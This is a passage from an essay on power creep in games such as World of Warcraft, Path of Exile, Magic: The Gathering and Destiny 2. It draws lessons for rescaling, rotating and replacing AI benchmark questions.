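Blizzard intended its second squish, in July 2018, to leave the length and danger of fights unchanged, but players complained at once that low-level monsters took too long to kill. Blizzard Watch's *Blizzard didn’t intend to make leveling slower in patch 8.0* (2018) quotes Hazzikostas's account of the investigation. The team assumed it had miscalculated and checked the raw data, which showed no clear anomaly. Testers then compared the old and new versions of the game side by side. They fought the same enemies in both with a level-70 character in typical quest gear (item level 115 in the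 old version and 79 in the new one) and found the differences that players had reported.

"We genuinely don't know where exactly the problem lies," Hazzikostas wrote in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *World of Warcraft's early-level combat is broken*. Gear might have lost too much power, the armour formula might be wrong, or the curve might have the wrong shape in the middle levels. Without waiting for an answer, Blizzard cut the health of creatures between levels 1 and 100 by up to 24% and their damage by up to 16% (Blizzard Watch, 2018). If the 24% cut in health was the right size, some fights had been lasting about a third longer than intended.

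This account is more convincing than most developer posts because Blizzard was admitting a mistake to annoyed customers, players had noticed the problem independently, and a controlled comparison confirmed it.

The same patch had other problems. PC Gamer's *World of Warcraft's 8.0 patch is kind of a mess right now* reported that harder versions of some dungeons gave weaker gear than easier ones, and that several achievements and quest lines had stopped working.

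The Midnight squish, which arrived on 20 January 2026, had similar problems with some items and effects. Blizzard warned in its *Midnight Beta Test Development Notes* that it might have missed some gear or effects and squished others too harshly. Icy Veins' *Midnight’s Stat Squish Turns Old WoW Items Practically Useless* found that a Major Healing Potion, from the game's early years, now restored fewer than five points of health. A fully geared character had about 150,000.

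Old raids were another worry. ConsolePCGaming's *Soloing old raids becomes much tougher with the Midnight pre-patch* relayed a Reddit user's report that a boss that died in 20 to 30 seconds in the live game took ten minutes in the test version. That is one player's experience of unfinished software. Two days after the patch's release, though, Blizzard had to correct an error that had applied the special scaling for old content to characters still levelling through a recent expansion, according to Icy Veins' *Unholy Death Knights Took a Hit in Today’s Hotfixes* (2026).

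Almost all these failures occurred in low levels, old raids and forgotten potions, not at the top of the game. This is probably because designers pay most attention to current high-end play, and because a small error in a formula grows as they apply it across twenty years of content.

### Adding breadth instead of levels

Koster thought that leaving the cap alone was probably the best way to slow mudflation. Blizzard considered this, and Hazzikostas told Kotaku Australia that the team had sometimes asked whether to remove levelling altogether, but that every replacement it came up with "sounded a whole lot like levels, but with a different name". Blizzard Watch's *How would you feel if WoW expansions no longer included new levels?* (2022) reported that the team had still not found an ideal solution.

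Blizzard added other ways to advance alongside levels. The 2016 expansion Legion gave each character an Artifact Weapon that players kept improving after reaching the level cap. Hazzikostas liked having a goal to work towards at maximum level and wanted to keep that feeling in later expansions. But the weapon also made characters stronger, and its numbers inflated faster than any others in the game. The PC Gamer writer who covered the 2018 patch remembered having about 14 quadrillion points of Artifact Power.

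EverQuest had tried this much earlier. Its 2001 expansion, The Shadows of Luclin, left the cap at 60 and let high-level players put experience into "alternate advancement" points, which bought new abilities and permanent bonuses. This gave players something to earn without new levels and let two characters of the same level develop differently. But many of the bonuses simply increased health, damage or healing. As later expansions added more of them, veterans pulled far ahead of newcomers at the same level, and the studio eventually gave subscribers many of the older abilities automatically. It had also gone back to raising the cap by 2002.

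ArenaNet launched Guild Wars 2 in 2012 with a level cap of 80 and kept that cap in later expansions, which instead added features such as gliding, mounts and new styles of play for each profession. The game lowers the effective level of strong characters in easy regions, so old areas remain somewhat challenging. Players who return after years away can usually still use their best gear. Characters have still become more powerful, however. Three months after launch, ArenaNet added a slightly stronger grade of gear, which many players resented, and players have often found the new styles of play stronger than the originals.

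Keeping the level cap fixed seems to have slowed power creep a good deal in Guild Wars 2, but much less in EverQuest. This is probably because gliders in Guild Wars 2 let players reach new places without increasing their damage, while permanent damage bonuses in EverQuest strengthened characters much as extra levels would have. Both studios were changing many other things at the same time, so neither history isolates the effect of the cap.

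Breadth also has a drawback, because people can manage only so much of it. Blizzard removed many abilities for the 2014 expansion after finding that some players felt they needed dozens of keyboard shortcuts, and in a few extreme cases over a hundred, according to its post on Wowhead.

### What to expect from harder benchmarks and rescaled scores

If the analogy with games holds, a harder replacement benchmark will work like a new raid tier. It should separate the best models again, and how long it does so will depend on how far its difficulty exceeds their ability and how fast they improve. A second replacement with the same increase in difficulty will last as long as the first only if progress stays steady. If progress speeds up, each replacement will last less time than the one before, just as Blizzard's raid tiers would have if players had started gaining two tiers' worth of gear from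 each raid.

Benchmark makers have an advantage over game designers because passing a benchmark does not make a model stronger, although developers may train towards the test. In World of Warcraft, beating a new raid gives players the gear that makes it easy. The increase in difficulty between benchmarks also does not have to excite anyone. It only has to put the best models near the middle of the scale, which an evaluator can check by running them before release.

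Blizzard's overlapping tiers are worth copying in benchmarks. In Legion, the second-easiest setting of the last raid gave gear of the same item level (930) as the hardest setting of the previous raid. If a new benchmark began at about the difficulty where the old one ends, some models would get middling scores on both, which is necessary for linking the two.

Rescaling benchmark scores is the counterpart of the squish, and it should not reduce saturation. Suppose two models get 98% and 99% on a test of 500 items. The gap is about 1.3 standard errors, too small to rule out luck. Dividing both scores by ten also divides the gap and the error by ten. A scale that stretches the top, such as the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, makes the gap look much bigger (3.89 against 4.60), but the error grows too, and the gap is still about 1.3 standard errors. Rounding the rescaled scores can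 make them harder to tell apart, as it did for the characters at levels 76 to 79.

A new scale can still make results easier to read, which is what Blizzard wanted. But if a benchmark's maintainer also drops flawed items, changes the weights or rewrites the instructions at the same time, the new scores may differ from the old ones for reasons that can't be identified from a conversion formula. Blizzard found its error only because it could still run the old version of the game. A maintainer should likewise keep the old test working and run the same models on both versions, including weak models, since a conversion that works for the best systems may be wrong for the rest.

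## Designers' accounts: wipes, seasons and retired content

Blizzard designed its squishes so that players would lose nothing. Other studios have dealt with power creep by taking power away, in three main ways. A wipe deletes everyone's progress. A season starts everyone afresh in a separate version of the game but keeps their old characters outside it. Rotation, which comes from card games, bars old cards from the main format but leaves them legal in another.

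Wipes are the oldest of the three practices. Koster writes in *The Tiers of Data Storage* that some of the earliest MUDs did not save players' characters at all. Many later ones saved characters but deleted them all every few months. Today wipes survive mainly in test versions of games, where players expect them. According to Prima Games' *Path of Exile Interview with Grinding Gear Games CEO Chris Wilson*, the studio planned a "final wipe" of its action role-playing game before the open beta in 2013.

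The ladder in Blizzard's Diablo II, which ranked characters by experience, was an early example of a season. When a ladder ended, its characters moved to the permanent part of the game, and players had to start again at level 1 to join the next ladder. Path of Exile's leagues work similarly. In its notes for one league, which TechPowerUp reposted, the studio promises "a fresh start in a new economy" and says that all old characters and gear remain in Standard, the permanent league.

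Standard means the opposite in Magic: The Gathering, the trading-card game that Wizards of the Coast has published since 1993. There it is the rotating format, which admits only the sets of roughly the last two or three years, and older cards stay legal in other formats. Blizzard's online card game Hearthstone also has a rotating Standard, plus a format called Wild that keeps everything. A new Hearthstone "year" begins each spring, when the oldest expansions leave Standard. The Year of the Wolf, for example, opened with a 145-card expansion, according to Blizzard's *26.0 Patch Notes*.

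### Path of Exile's leagues

Winter's *Watch Grinding Gear's Chris Wilson Talk Path Of Exile Development At GDC* summarises a 2019 talk by Chris Wilson, then the head of Grinding Gear Games. Wilson said the studio at first aimed for an average of at least 10,000 people playing at once. Early updates drew far more than that at their peaks, but numbers fell between updates, which came at irregular intervals. On the advice of a well-known streamer, the studio switched to regular updates, each with something specific to attract different kinds of players, and settled on one every 13 weeks.

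The Escapist's *Path of Exile 10 Years Later* gives a launch peak of just under 70,000 players and describes a recovery after regular three-month leagues began in March 2016. The abstract of Wilson's talk *Designing 'Path of Exile' to Be Played Forever* puts the growth since 2013 at "hundreds of thousands to millions of active players". It is unclear how much of this came from the resets, because every league also brought new content. Game Wisdom's *The Design Philosophy Behind POE 2's Seasonal Model* points out that in the sequel, Path of Exile 2, the overwhelming majority of players choose the new league even though the permanent one stays open. That suggests people like starting again, but they may also choose the new league because it has the newest content.

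In a Reddit thread about the talk, one player worried that 13 weeks of chasing goals would burn people out before the next league. Negitivefrags, one of the studio's developers, replied that the player had more or less summarised the talk. Its central thesis was that making players want to return next cycle is better than trying to keep them playing forever.

A fixed cycle is hard to keep. Winter reports that the studio relied on procedural generation, several overlapping kinds of randomness and the reuse of old content to keep to its schedule. Even so, one league in 2020 took 14 weeks and came out a week late, according to *Path of Exile 2 beta delayed to 2021 due to coronavirus* (2020). The launch of Path of Exile 2 caused a much longer delay. Grinding Gear Games (2024) extended its current league into 2025 because it could not launch another that year. The next one arrived in June 2025,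 eleven months after its predecessor. PCGamesN's *Path of Exile 3.26 pushes the free ARPG away from PoE 2* reports that the studio had by then moved to four-month leagues for both games.

### What a season leaves in place

A new league removes the gear and money that players have accumulated, but not the stronger abilities that the studio has added to the rules or what players have learned. In July 2021, after five years of regular leagues, Grinding Gear Games announced that characters' damage was "way too high". Many players were finishing mid-difficulty boss fights in a fraction of a second, often before the boss had used an ability. The studio blamed new mechanics, changes to old ones and players' "improved collective understanding of the game".

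After 30 major updates, Path of Exile's developers estimated that characters were about ten times as strong as at the start of the game, according to MeinMMO's *Path of Exile becomes much harder with the new update*. If the growth was steady, that is about 8% per update. The studio had designed each league's new content for how strong characters were at the time but left the core content alone, so the story kept getting easier.

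The studio cut damage by between 20% and 40% for characters built entirely around it. If growth had continued at 8% per update, three to seven more updates would have cancelled the cut. In *Fix Power Creep*, a forum post from late 2025, a player complains that player power has kept climbing and asks for another patch like the one in 2021. This is one player's opinion, but it roughly matches the calculation.

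Wilson defended the cut in a letter to players, quoted in *Grinding Gear Games CEO Addresses Concerns About Changes*, saying that the game had been hitting a "breaking point" with power creep. The studio then disclosed that 23% fewer players had joined at launch than at its all-time record, and conceded that one set of changes, to the cost of using abilities, had been too extreme (GameBanshee's *Path of Exile* reprints the statement). MeinMMO's *Path of Exile was really too hard* reports that Wilson later put the loss of revenue at about 30%, mostly because of this update. Players who had willingly given up all their gear every three months objected when the studio weakened their abilities.

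### Does rotation stop power creep or hide it?

Magic's designers introduced rotation because they concluded that the format would break under the weight if every card stayed in it, according to a transcript in the forum thread *Standard is going to kill this game*. The speaker, apparently from the game's research and development department, said that telling customers "you can't play cards you own" was "a very radical idea".

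The fear is reasonable even if designers never make cards stronger on purpose. Players build decks from the best cards available, and as the pool grows, its best card keeps getting better by chance alone. If each card's strength were drawn at random from the same bell curve, the best of 1,000 cards would on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 would be 3.9 above it. Rotation stops this kind of growth by keeping the pool at about the same size.

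Rotation does not stop designers from making each new set stronger than the last. If every year's cards are 5% stronger than the previous year's, the newest cards in a three-year format are only about 10% stronger than the oldest, and the difference may be hard to notice. After ten years, new cards are 63% stronger than the original ones, but rotation hides this growth by removing the originals from the format.

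Mark Rosewater, Magic's head designer, denies that the game's power rises in this way. Commander's Herald's *Six Examples of Power Creep in Magic* quotes his 2021 comparison of the game to an Escher stairwell, which seems to climb forever but leads back to where it began. He said that designers strengthen some kinds of cards and weaken others, rotation removes cards from the system, and players "focus on what's powerful", so power always seems to be going up. According to MTG Wiki's *Power creep*, creatures were weak compared with spells in Alpha, the first set, and designers have been strengthening them ever since.

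The evidence for this view is mixed. Commander's Herald cites another Magic writer, Stoddard, who argues that Alpha is still the most powerful set, judging by the cards that tournaments have banned or restricted. But a ban list includes only the most extreme cards and is weak evidence about ordinary ones, and the same article insists that individual cards have measurably improved. Wizards of the Coast's *Dealing With Power Creep* concedes that the company sometimes prints a card strictly better than an old one, though it tries to do so less often.

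A better check would be to look at formats where old and new cards are both legal. If new cards keep replacing old ones there, power is rising even if Standard doesn't show it. Another idea, from the column *Yawgmoth's Whimsy #314*, is to compare the Standard decks that the same world-class players chose in different years.

### Destiny 2

Bungie tried to bring rotation to Destiny 2, an online shooter in which players collect guns and armour. Each piece of gear has a Power level, and until 2020 players could raise any weapon's Power indefinitely through infusion. In *Destiny 2020 Director's Cut* (2020), the game's director, Luke Smith, compared this to a version of Magic in which every card stays legal in every format. He had met players who used one rifle, Breakneck, for everything and would never need another.

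Smith wrote that permanent weapons caused power creep and that the team spent more and more time retesting old ones. Permanence also made new weapons duller, because the team could not risk making a gun exceptional if it would be in the game forever. To solve this, Bungie set a fixed limit on infusion for most weapons, so that they would be useful in the hardest activities for only 9 to 15 months. After that, players could still use them where Power did not matter.

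Four months later Bungie announced that it would remove parts of the game itself. DeeJ (2020) explained in *Building a Viable Future in Destiny 2* that the game took up as much as 115 gigabytes and was growing by about 25 a year, and that a stable update took days instead of hours to produce. Players hardly used some of the old content. The Warmind expansion's campaign accounted for 0.3% of playing time in a recent season, while the expansion took up 5% of the installation. Bungie had solved the same problem before by releasing Destiny 2 as a sequel, which in effect wiped everyone's progress from the first game. It now considered that decision a mistake that had taken a full year to repair.

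In November 2020 Bungie moved five destinations and their campaigns, along with the original story campaign, the Red War, into what it called the Destiny Content Vault. Bungie said vaulted content might return, and it later brought back the Vault of Glass, a raid from the first game. The Red War never returned, and Dexerto's *Destiny 2’s extinct Red War campaign is the best argument* says that court papers from 2025 removed any doubt about its future.

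Players hated these changes, in part because they had paid for some of the missing content, according to PC Gamer's *Remember all those Destiny 2 guns you deleted after they got sunset*. Bungie retreated in stages. In Bungie's *Destiny 2021 Update* (2021), the assistant game director, Joe Blackburn, announced that no more gear would hit a limit. He said the limits had partly worked, because they had changed which weapons people used and made the game easier to balance. But they had also made rewards feel "like they have an expiration date" and made playing older content feel shallow. Without the limits, Bungie would have to weaken the strongest weapons directly.

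Bungie stopped removing expansions in 2022 but kept rotating out seasonal content, according to PC Gamer's *Bungie will no longer sunset whole expansions from Destiny 2*. In 2024 it lifted the remaining limits on old weapons. By then many players had dismantled theirs to free storage space, and Bungie apologised that it could not restore them.

A year later Bungie tried something closer to a season. Players could climb from Power 200 to 550, and the studio planned to reset everyone to 200 every six months. It withdrew the plan in October 2025, around the time the game's daily peak on Steam, the main PC games store, fell to a record low of 16,067 players, as PC Gamer's *As Destiny 2 hits its lowest ever daily peak* reports. That figure excludes other platforms, and players had many other complaints about the game. Bungie released its final live-service update on 9 June 2026 (Gematsu's *Destiny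 2 final live service content update launches June 9* (2026)). Resets alone can't explain the decline, which came years after Bungie had abandoned its first set.

### Why players accept some resets

Path of Exile takes away far more than Destiny 2 did, yet players return for it several times a year. The most obvious difference is that Path of Exile players keep what they had. Their old characters survive in the permanent league with all their gear, just as old Magic cards are still legal in some format that people take seriously. Kotaku Australia noted that Destiny 2's retired guns worked only in activities such as casual matches and patrols. Players who loved the Red War campaign had nowhere to play it.

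The timing of the notice also matters. Players who join a league know from the start that it will end. Bungie changed the rules for weapons that players had spent years collecting on the understanding that they could keep them. It let players keep gear they already owned when it vaulted the destinations, and it gave several months' notice, but the notice came after they had collected the weapons.

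Letting players keep their old characters and warning them of a reset may not be enough to prevent objections. Under Bungie's 2025 plan, players would have kept their gear and known about the reset in advance, but they still objected. The PC Gamer writer described the climb to 550 as "agonisingly slow" and an artificial barrier between players and the rewards they wanted. In Path of Exile, by contrast, building a new character under new rules is much of the attraction. Players seem to accept losing their progress if they enjoy earning it again.

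These explanations fit the cases, but none of the studios tested them. The two games also attract different people, since players who dislike starting over have probably quit Path of Exile.

### What to expect from benchmarks that replace their questions

Some benchmarks replace their questions on a schedule, or date each one so that evaluators can limit a test to questions newer than the model's training data. If the comparison with games holds, this should restore fairness, because new questions make memorised answers useless without reducing a model's ability, just as a new league makes old gear useless without reducing players' skill. Suppose model A can solve 88% of a test without memorisation and has memorised the answers to half the rest, so it scores 94%. Model B has memorised nothing and scores 91%. On new questions of the same difficulty, A should score about 88% and B about 91%,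 which correctly ranks B higher.

New questions alone probably won't fix saturation. Two models that legitimately score 98% and 99% will do about as well on fresh questions of equal difficulty, just as Path of Exile's characters kept killing bosses in a fraction of a second league after league. The maintainer also has to make the questions harder, and can check their difficulty in advance by running existing models on them. Game studios have a harder time checking difficulty in advance. Negitivefrags pointed out that designers can't accurately set a challenge to last a month without a month to test it, and that players tend to find faster ways than expected.

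A fresh start is only fair if everyone starts at the same time. GamesRadar+'s *Path of Exile co-creator and Grinding Gear Games co-founder* reports that Wilson has since called favouring streamers in Path of Exile a mistake. A developer who sees a benchmark's new questions early has a similar advantage. Delays are also a problem, because leaked questions stay in use until their replacements are ready. Path of Exile's eleven-month gap shows how easily a schedule slips when the same staff have another project.

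Continuity is a harder problem for benchmarks than for games, because an evaluator needs to know whether this year's models are better than last year's, while nobody needs to know whether the winner of one league would have beaten the winner of another. Replacing some questions at a time, like rotation, works better than replacing them all at once, like a wipe, which leaves no questions in common. If a maintainer replaces a quarter of the questions every three months, each question lasts a year, and consecutive versions share three-quarters of their questions, far more than the 20% that test designers traditionally recommend.

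But the shared questions are also the most likely to have leaked. Suppose new models score 80% on the shared questions and 70% on the new ones, so the new questions seem ten points harder. If five of those 80 points come from leaked answers, the new questions are only five points harder, and correcting by ten would overstate the models' progress by five points.

Old models are a safer way to link two sets of questions. A model that predates both sets can't have trained on either, so its scores without web search show how the sets differ in difficulty, as long as it gets a fair share of each right and wrong. This is like following the same Magic players from year to year, except that the model doesn't keep learning as the players do.

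The link is lost if the old questions are deleted, so a maintainer should remove them from the main score but keep them. When Bungie lifted the limits on its old weapons four years later, only players who had kept those weapons benefited.

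## Records from running games: how long new, generated and endless content lasts

The most detailed play records of how long hard content lasts come from World of Warcraft. When a new raid opens, the top guilds (permanent teams of players) race to be the first in the world to kill its last boss on the hardest setting. Players call each attempt a pull.

### Two decades of raid races

The table shows how many days the winning guild took to complete each of a selection of raids. Most figures come from Method, a guild that competes in the races and publishes their history, and the rest come from news reports. The count usually starts when the hardest setting opens. For Molten Core, the first raid, it starts when the game launched, so it includes the time players took to level up.

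| Years | Days until the first guild finished each raid |
| --- | --- |
| 2005–06 | 153, 113 |
| 2007–08 | 73, 130, 26, 21, 62 |
| 2010–11 | 27, 38, 14, 14 |
| 2012 | 3, 5, 5 |
| 2014–15 | 4, 10, 16 |
| 2016–17 | under 1, 3, 11, 19, 8 |
| 2018–20 | 8, 7, 9, 12, 10 |
| 2021–22 | 7, 19 |
| 2022–23 | 10, 6, 12 |
| 2024–25 | 13, 12, 12 |
| Spring 2026 | 3, 6 |

The early raids took months to beat, while the median since 2012 is between eight and nine days. Several of the longest times have little to do with skill. C'Thun, the boss that survived for 113 days in 2006, was mathematically impossible to beat, according to Mein-MMO's *WoW Classic*, and died a few hours after Blizzard weakened it. Method's *The Burning Crusade Release* describes the boss that lasted 130 days as unkillable before a patch. It attributes the 62 days in 2008 to gating, in which a studio opens a raid in stages. Its dates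 for two other raids, listed at 26 and 21 days, imply that they were beaten about a week sooner than listed.

Guilds also play far more hours per day than they used to. Wormie, an early raider, recalls in *Wormie's Classic Vanilla* that everyone raided from about seven in the evening until midnight and nobody took a day off work. PC Gamer's *The history of the Race to World First in World of Warcraft* describes 16-hour raid days. Twelve such days total 192 hours, the same as about 38 of Wormie's five-hour evenings.

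Guilds haven't clearly become faster at finishing new raids since 2012, despite many more years of practice. The three raids of 2012 lasted three to five days (Method's *Mists of Pandaria*), the three opened between December 2022 and November 2023 lasted six to twelve (Method's *Dragonflight*), and those of 2024 and 2025 lasted twelve or thirteen (Method's *The War Within*). The two in spring 2026 were short again (Method's *Midnight*). The number of pulls the winners needed on the last boss hasn't fallen steadily either. It was 248 in early 2017, 359 in 2019, 404 in 2024 and 311 in September 2026. By building harder fights, Blizzard has usually kept the best players busy for between a few days and two weeks.

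Blizzard has not been able to control precisely how many days a raid lasts. Emerald Nightmare, in 2016, lasted 18 hours before a guild first cleared it, and a raid from the same expansion lasted 19 days the following year. Method's *Battle for Azeroth* says people expected a quick race in a 2019 raid with only two bosses, but the second boss took over 700 attempts. In one of the 2025 raids, the last boss took fewer attempts than the one before it. Defector's *World of Warcraft Won't Stop Torturing Some of Its Most Hardcore Players* describes a raid whose sixth boss was too hard and whose next three were far too easy.

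Even in a well-paced raid, many bosses do not test the best guilds. Icy Veins' *World First Nerub-ar Palace Race Concludes After 1,003 Combined Pulls* lists the pulls (attempts) for each of the eight bosses in a 2024 raid: one each for the first four, then 120, 304, 171 and 404. These appear to be the winning guild's own counts, although the article presents them as totals for all guilds. Half the bosses therefore did not separate the top teams, though they could still separate ordinary ones.

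### Practice, published strategies and changes during the race

In 2019 Blizzard re-released the original game as World of Warcraft Classic, which let players retry challenges they already knew. The first players had taken 69 days to kill the dragon Onyxia and 153 to finish Molten Core. A European guild called APES did both within six days of the Classic launch, according to Kotaku's *European Guild Blazes Through WoW Classic’s First 2 Raids In 6 Days*. Its raid leader told the gaming site MGG that the guild had played for five years on private servers, which are unofficial copies of the old game, and had completed Molten Core more than 200 times. Ten Ton Hammer's *Onyxia and Ragnaros Are Already Dead in WoW Classic* puts the guild's kills of Molten Core's last boss at well over 500.

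Characters in Classic were stronger than in early 2005 because it used the original game's final rules. But APES beat the last boss on its first attempt with some characters below the level cap, so practice probably explains much of the difference, which makes this the closest case in these records to a contaminated test.

Published strategies seem to matter less in a new raid. Until 2018 the top guilds kept their methods secret, and some logged out in the wrong gear so that rivals could not inspect their characters. Then the guild Method began streaming its attempts, and others followed. The median time in the table was nine days for 2014 to 2017 and ten for 2018 to 2025, so streaming did not obviously speed up the winners. But the winners had nobody ahead of them to copy, so the guilds that finished later are a better test.

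In the 2024 race, Liquid won after 404 pulls, and the next two guilds needed 449 and 425, according to Blizzard Watch's *Race to World First Day 13* (2024). Method's *Race to World First* (2026) gives counts for five guilds that finished after Liquid in September 2026. Four of them needed more pulls than Liquid's 311, and one needed only 270. The later guilds still needed hundreds of attempts even though they knew what to do. They may have been weaker than Liquid, and they might have needed even more attempts without the streams.

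A guild that has killed a boss once can still struggle to do it again. Raid bosses return each week, and Liquid needed 23 pulls to beat the second-last boss again, while Method needed eight. Guilds also pause their attempts on a boss so they can collect gear. In "splits", the team divides into several groups and does extra runs on an easier setting, so that more gear reaches the characters who need it. Liquid finished at least seven of these against the easier version of the last boss before returning to the harder one.

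Blizzard also changes boss fights during the race. In 2024 it first weakened a boss on the fourth day (Blizzard Watch's *Nerubar Palace Race To World First*). In the 2026 race, Liquid's raid leader said Blizzard was working to block a trick that let players avoid the last boss's final mechanics, so Echo, another guild, was trying to finish before the fix as well as before Liquid. Two guilds with similar times may therefore have faced different fights with different gear.

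### The players who leave the records

The race covers only a few elite teams. Records of ordinary players cover more people, but mainly those who keep playing. Icy Veins' *WoW Just Set a Decade-High Mythic Raiding Record* counts log entries, each recording one character's part in one boss kill on the hardest setting. Over two weeks in 2026, there were about 430,000 entries for an early boss and 29,000 for the last. The range of difficulty clearly separated players, but the counts don't show how many gave up, were still practising or never wanted to go further.

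They also omit groups that upload no logs, and they count a character again for each new kill. The record participation that Icy Veins reports may have had several causes besides enthusiasm for the fights, including easier access to gear and fewer restrictions on forming groups.

Unchanged content can look easier when weaker players quit. Suppose 500 strong players win 80% of their fights and 500 weak ones win 30%, so the average is 55%. If 400 of the weak players quit, the average rises to about 72%, although nobody has improved. A studio that sees the rise might make the game harder and drive out more of the struggling players. To avoid this mistake, it would have to track the same players over time, including those who left.

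### How games generate content

Building each raid by hand is slow. Procedural generation makes content by algorithm, in roughly three steps:

1. Designers write rules, such as a list of room types and the ways they can connect.
2. The program takes a number called a seed and uses it to make a sequence of random-looking choices under those rules. The same seed and rules always give the same result.
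3. The program checks constraints, such as whether a player can reach the exit, and repairs or rejects levels that fail.

A few parts can be combined in an enormous number of ways. If a dungeon is a chain of ten rooms, each chosen from 20 designs, there are 20¹⁰ possible dungeons, or about ten trillion. But if the designs are chosen at random, a player will have seen all 20 after about 72 rooms on average, or just over seven dungeons.

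Kate Compton, a game developer and AI researcher who worked on the game Spore, calls this the "ten thousand bowls of oatmeal" problem. Every bowl is mathematically unique, but nobody cares about the differences. Cross (2017) reports in *Practical procedural generation (for everyone!)* that Compton would rather have a few distinct things than a vast number that players can't tell apart. Her rule of thumb is to ask whether anyone would write fan fiction about a generated object.

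*Landmarks, Monuments, and Beacons* (2025) summarises Compton's distinction between two kinds of variety. Perceptual differentiation is the feeling that one thing is not identical to the last. Perceptual uniqueness is stronger and means that a thing has a character of its own. Generators can easily achieve differentiation without uniqueness.

Mathematics also helps explain why large numbers of outputs mean so little. In *Why Oatmeal is Cheap*, Rabii and Cook (2023) prove a relationship between the number of things a generator can make and the complexity of the most complex one. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Put simply, anyone who has the generator can specify one of its outputs by giving its position in the list of all outputs. No Man's Sky, a space exploration game, has about 18 quintillion planets, or 2⁶⁴. A 64-bit number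 can identify any of them, so each planet adds at most eight bytes of information to what is already in the generator, and most of what makes any planet interesting has to come from the generator's rules.

Designers can select a generator's good results or narrow its rules. Compton went through as many of Spore's generated planets as she could and kept the seeds of the good ones, which was faster than writing a better algorithm. Boris the Brave's *Oatmeal Spice* (2026) recommends reducing variation. For example, generated pictures look much alike if each uses all the available colours, but they can differ clearly if each uses only two.

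### Measuring variety

Expressive range analysis is a common way to check what a generator makes. Gillian Smith and Jim Whitehead introduced it in 2010, according to *The Right Variety* (Withington and Tokarchuk, 2023). A designer generates a large set of levels, scores each one on two measures and plots the scores, usually as a heat map. Smith and Whitehead used linearity, which estimates how flat a level is, and leniency, which uses features such as jumps and enemies to estimate how easy it is. The more the levels spread across the plot, the more varied the generator's output is, at least on those two measures.

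Levels that look varied on a plot may still be alike in ways the plot doesn't measure. They might differ widely in flatness and ease but all have the same route from start to finish. If the two measures are closely correlated, much of the plot also stays empty because no level could have those combinations of values. Withington and Tokarchuk proposed ways to choose better pairs of measures and ranked more than 150 pairs on about 9,000 levels for Super Mario Bros. They also found that researchers often reuse the names of the original measures but calculate them differently, so two "leniency" scores may not be comparable.

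The measures may also not match what people notice. In *Not All the Same*, Berns, Volz and colleagues (2024) showed 456 people a level from Candy Crush Saga or The Legend of Zelda and asked which of two others looked more like it. They compared the answers with 12 computed measures. Two neural networks that compare images came closest overall. A count of the different tiles in each level, which ignores where they are, came third, ahead of most of the measures designed to capture patterns and symmetry.

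The experiment tested whether levels looked alike in still images, but not whether they played alike. Players may be able to use the same tactic on levels that look different, or need different tactics on levels that look similar. None of these studies of generators measured how many hours players took to get bored, so their results can explain why generated content wears out, but they don't include a lifespan to compare with the raid times.

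### Difficulty that rises by formula

Another way to extend content is to keep the fights and raise the numbers. Blizzard added Greater Rifts to Diablo III in 2014. Each is a randomly assembled dungeon with a 15-minute limit, in which players kill enough monsters to summon a boss and then kill the boss. Success opens higher levels. Monster health rises by 17% per level, so a monster with health H at one level has this much n levels later:

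H × 1.17ⁿ

From level 100 to level 150, monster health grows by a factor of about 2,570. Monster damage grows by roughly 2.3% a level at the high levels, or a factor of about three over the same 50 levels. For a player who can already survive, most of the added difficulty comes from having to deal more damage in the same 15 minutes. Doubling the player's damage offsets the added health of about 4.4 levels, and multiplying it by ten offsets nearly 15.

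The formula could have continued indefinitely, but Blizzard capped the levels at 150. Groups, and later solo players, cleared that level as new gear and stronger abilities arrived. The leaderboard could then rank the players who had cleared it only by how quickly they finished.

Greater Rift levels reflected playing time and luck as well as skill. Players could keep earning Paragon levels, which gave permanent bonuses, so more hours of play meant a stronger character. Each season started everyone from scratch, but some then played more hours than others. Some maps and monsters were also much more favourable than others, so serious players went "fishing", opening one rift after another and abandoning the bad ones. If one rift in 50 is good enough for a record, someone who opens ten has an 18% chance of finding one, and someone who opens 100 has an 87% chance.

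In 2017 Blizzard added weekly Challenge Rifts, in which everyone plays the same character on the same map. This removes most of the luck and all the advantage from gear, but a fixed map is easier to practise than a random one.

World of Warcraft's Mythic+ dungeons, which arrived in 2016, use a similar idea for groups of five. An item called a keystone sets the dungeon's level, and finishing within the time limit raises the keystone's level. Tampere University's *World of Warcraft's optimization crisis* explains that higher levels increase enemies' health and damage, and that modifiers change the fights. The increase has usually been around 8% to 10% per level, compounded. At 10%, enemies ten levels higher have about 2.6 times the health and damage.

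Enemies' damage rises as quickly as their health, so larger numbers can change what players have to do. A spell that takes 40% of a character's health at one level takes 104% ten levels later. Players who could once survive it and heal now have to interrupt or avoid it every time. Each spell changes play in this way only once. When every serious mistake is already fatal, players at higher levels mostly have to deal more damage before time runs out.

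Mythic+ has no fixed top level, but many of its lower levels were so easy for experienced players that they served little purpose. In April 2024 Blizzard compressed the scale by making the ordinary version of each dungeon about as hard as the old level 10, so the new level 10 roughly matched the old level 20. Like a squish, this changed the labels more than the challenge at the top, so anyone comparing records from before and after the change has to convert them.

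People keep playing these dungeons. Icy Veins' *Has The Catalyst Killed Raiding or Improved the Game?* reports more than 20 million runs in most regular seasons since late 2022. People play partly for rewards, so the figure is not proof that the difficulty itself stays interesting. Scoring makes groups easy to compare, but it has also led Blizzard to favour dungeons that suit it. The Tampere article points out that a sprawling underground city with a dozen bosses does not fit a 45-minute time trial.

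### Enemies that level up with the player

In The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion, which Bethesda released in 2006, many enemies gain levels along with the player. A beginner meets bandits in basic armour, and a powerful character meets bandits in some of the rarest armour. This keeps much of the world from becoming trivial and lets players explore it in almost any order. But they may spend hours becoming stronger and find ordinary fights no easier.

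The two-parameter formula from item response theory shows why a player's improvement doesn't show up in the win rate when enemies scale with ability. If the game keeps every enemy's difficulty one unit below the player's ability, the chance of winning stays at 73% as ability rises from 0 to 5.

Level in Oblivion can also be a poor measure of a character's fighting ability. The game calculates it from a chosen set of skills, which may include running and persuasion. A character who levels up mainly through those skills will meet tougher enemies without being much better at fighting. Because characters gain a level only when they sleep, players can also avoid sleeping and finish the main story at a very low level against weak enemies. Bethesda used more limited scaling in Skyrim, the next game in the series, where many areas have a minimum or maximum level.

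### What to expect from generated and size-scaled tests

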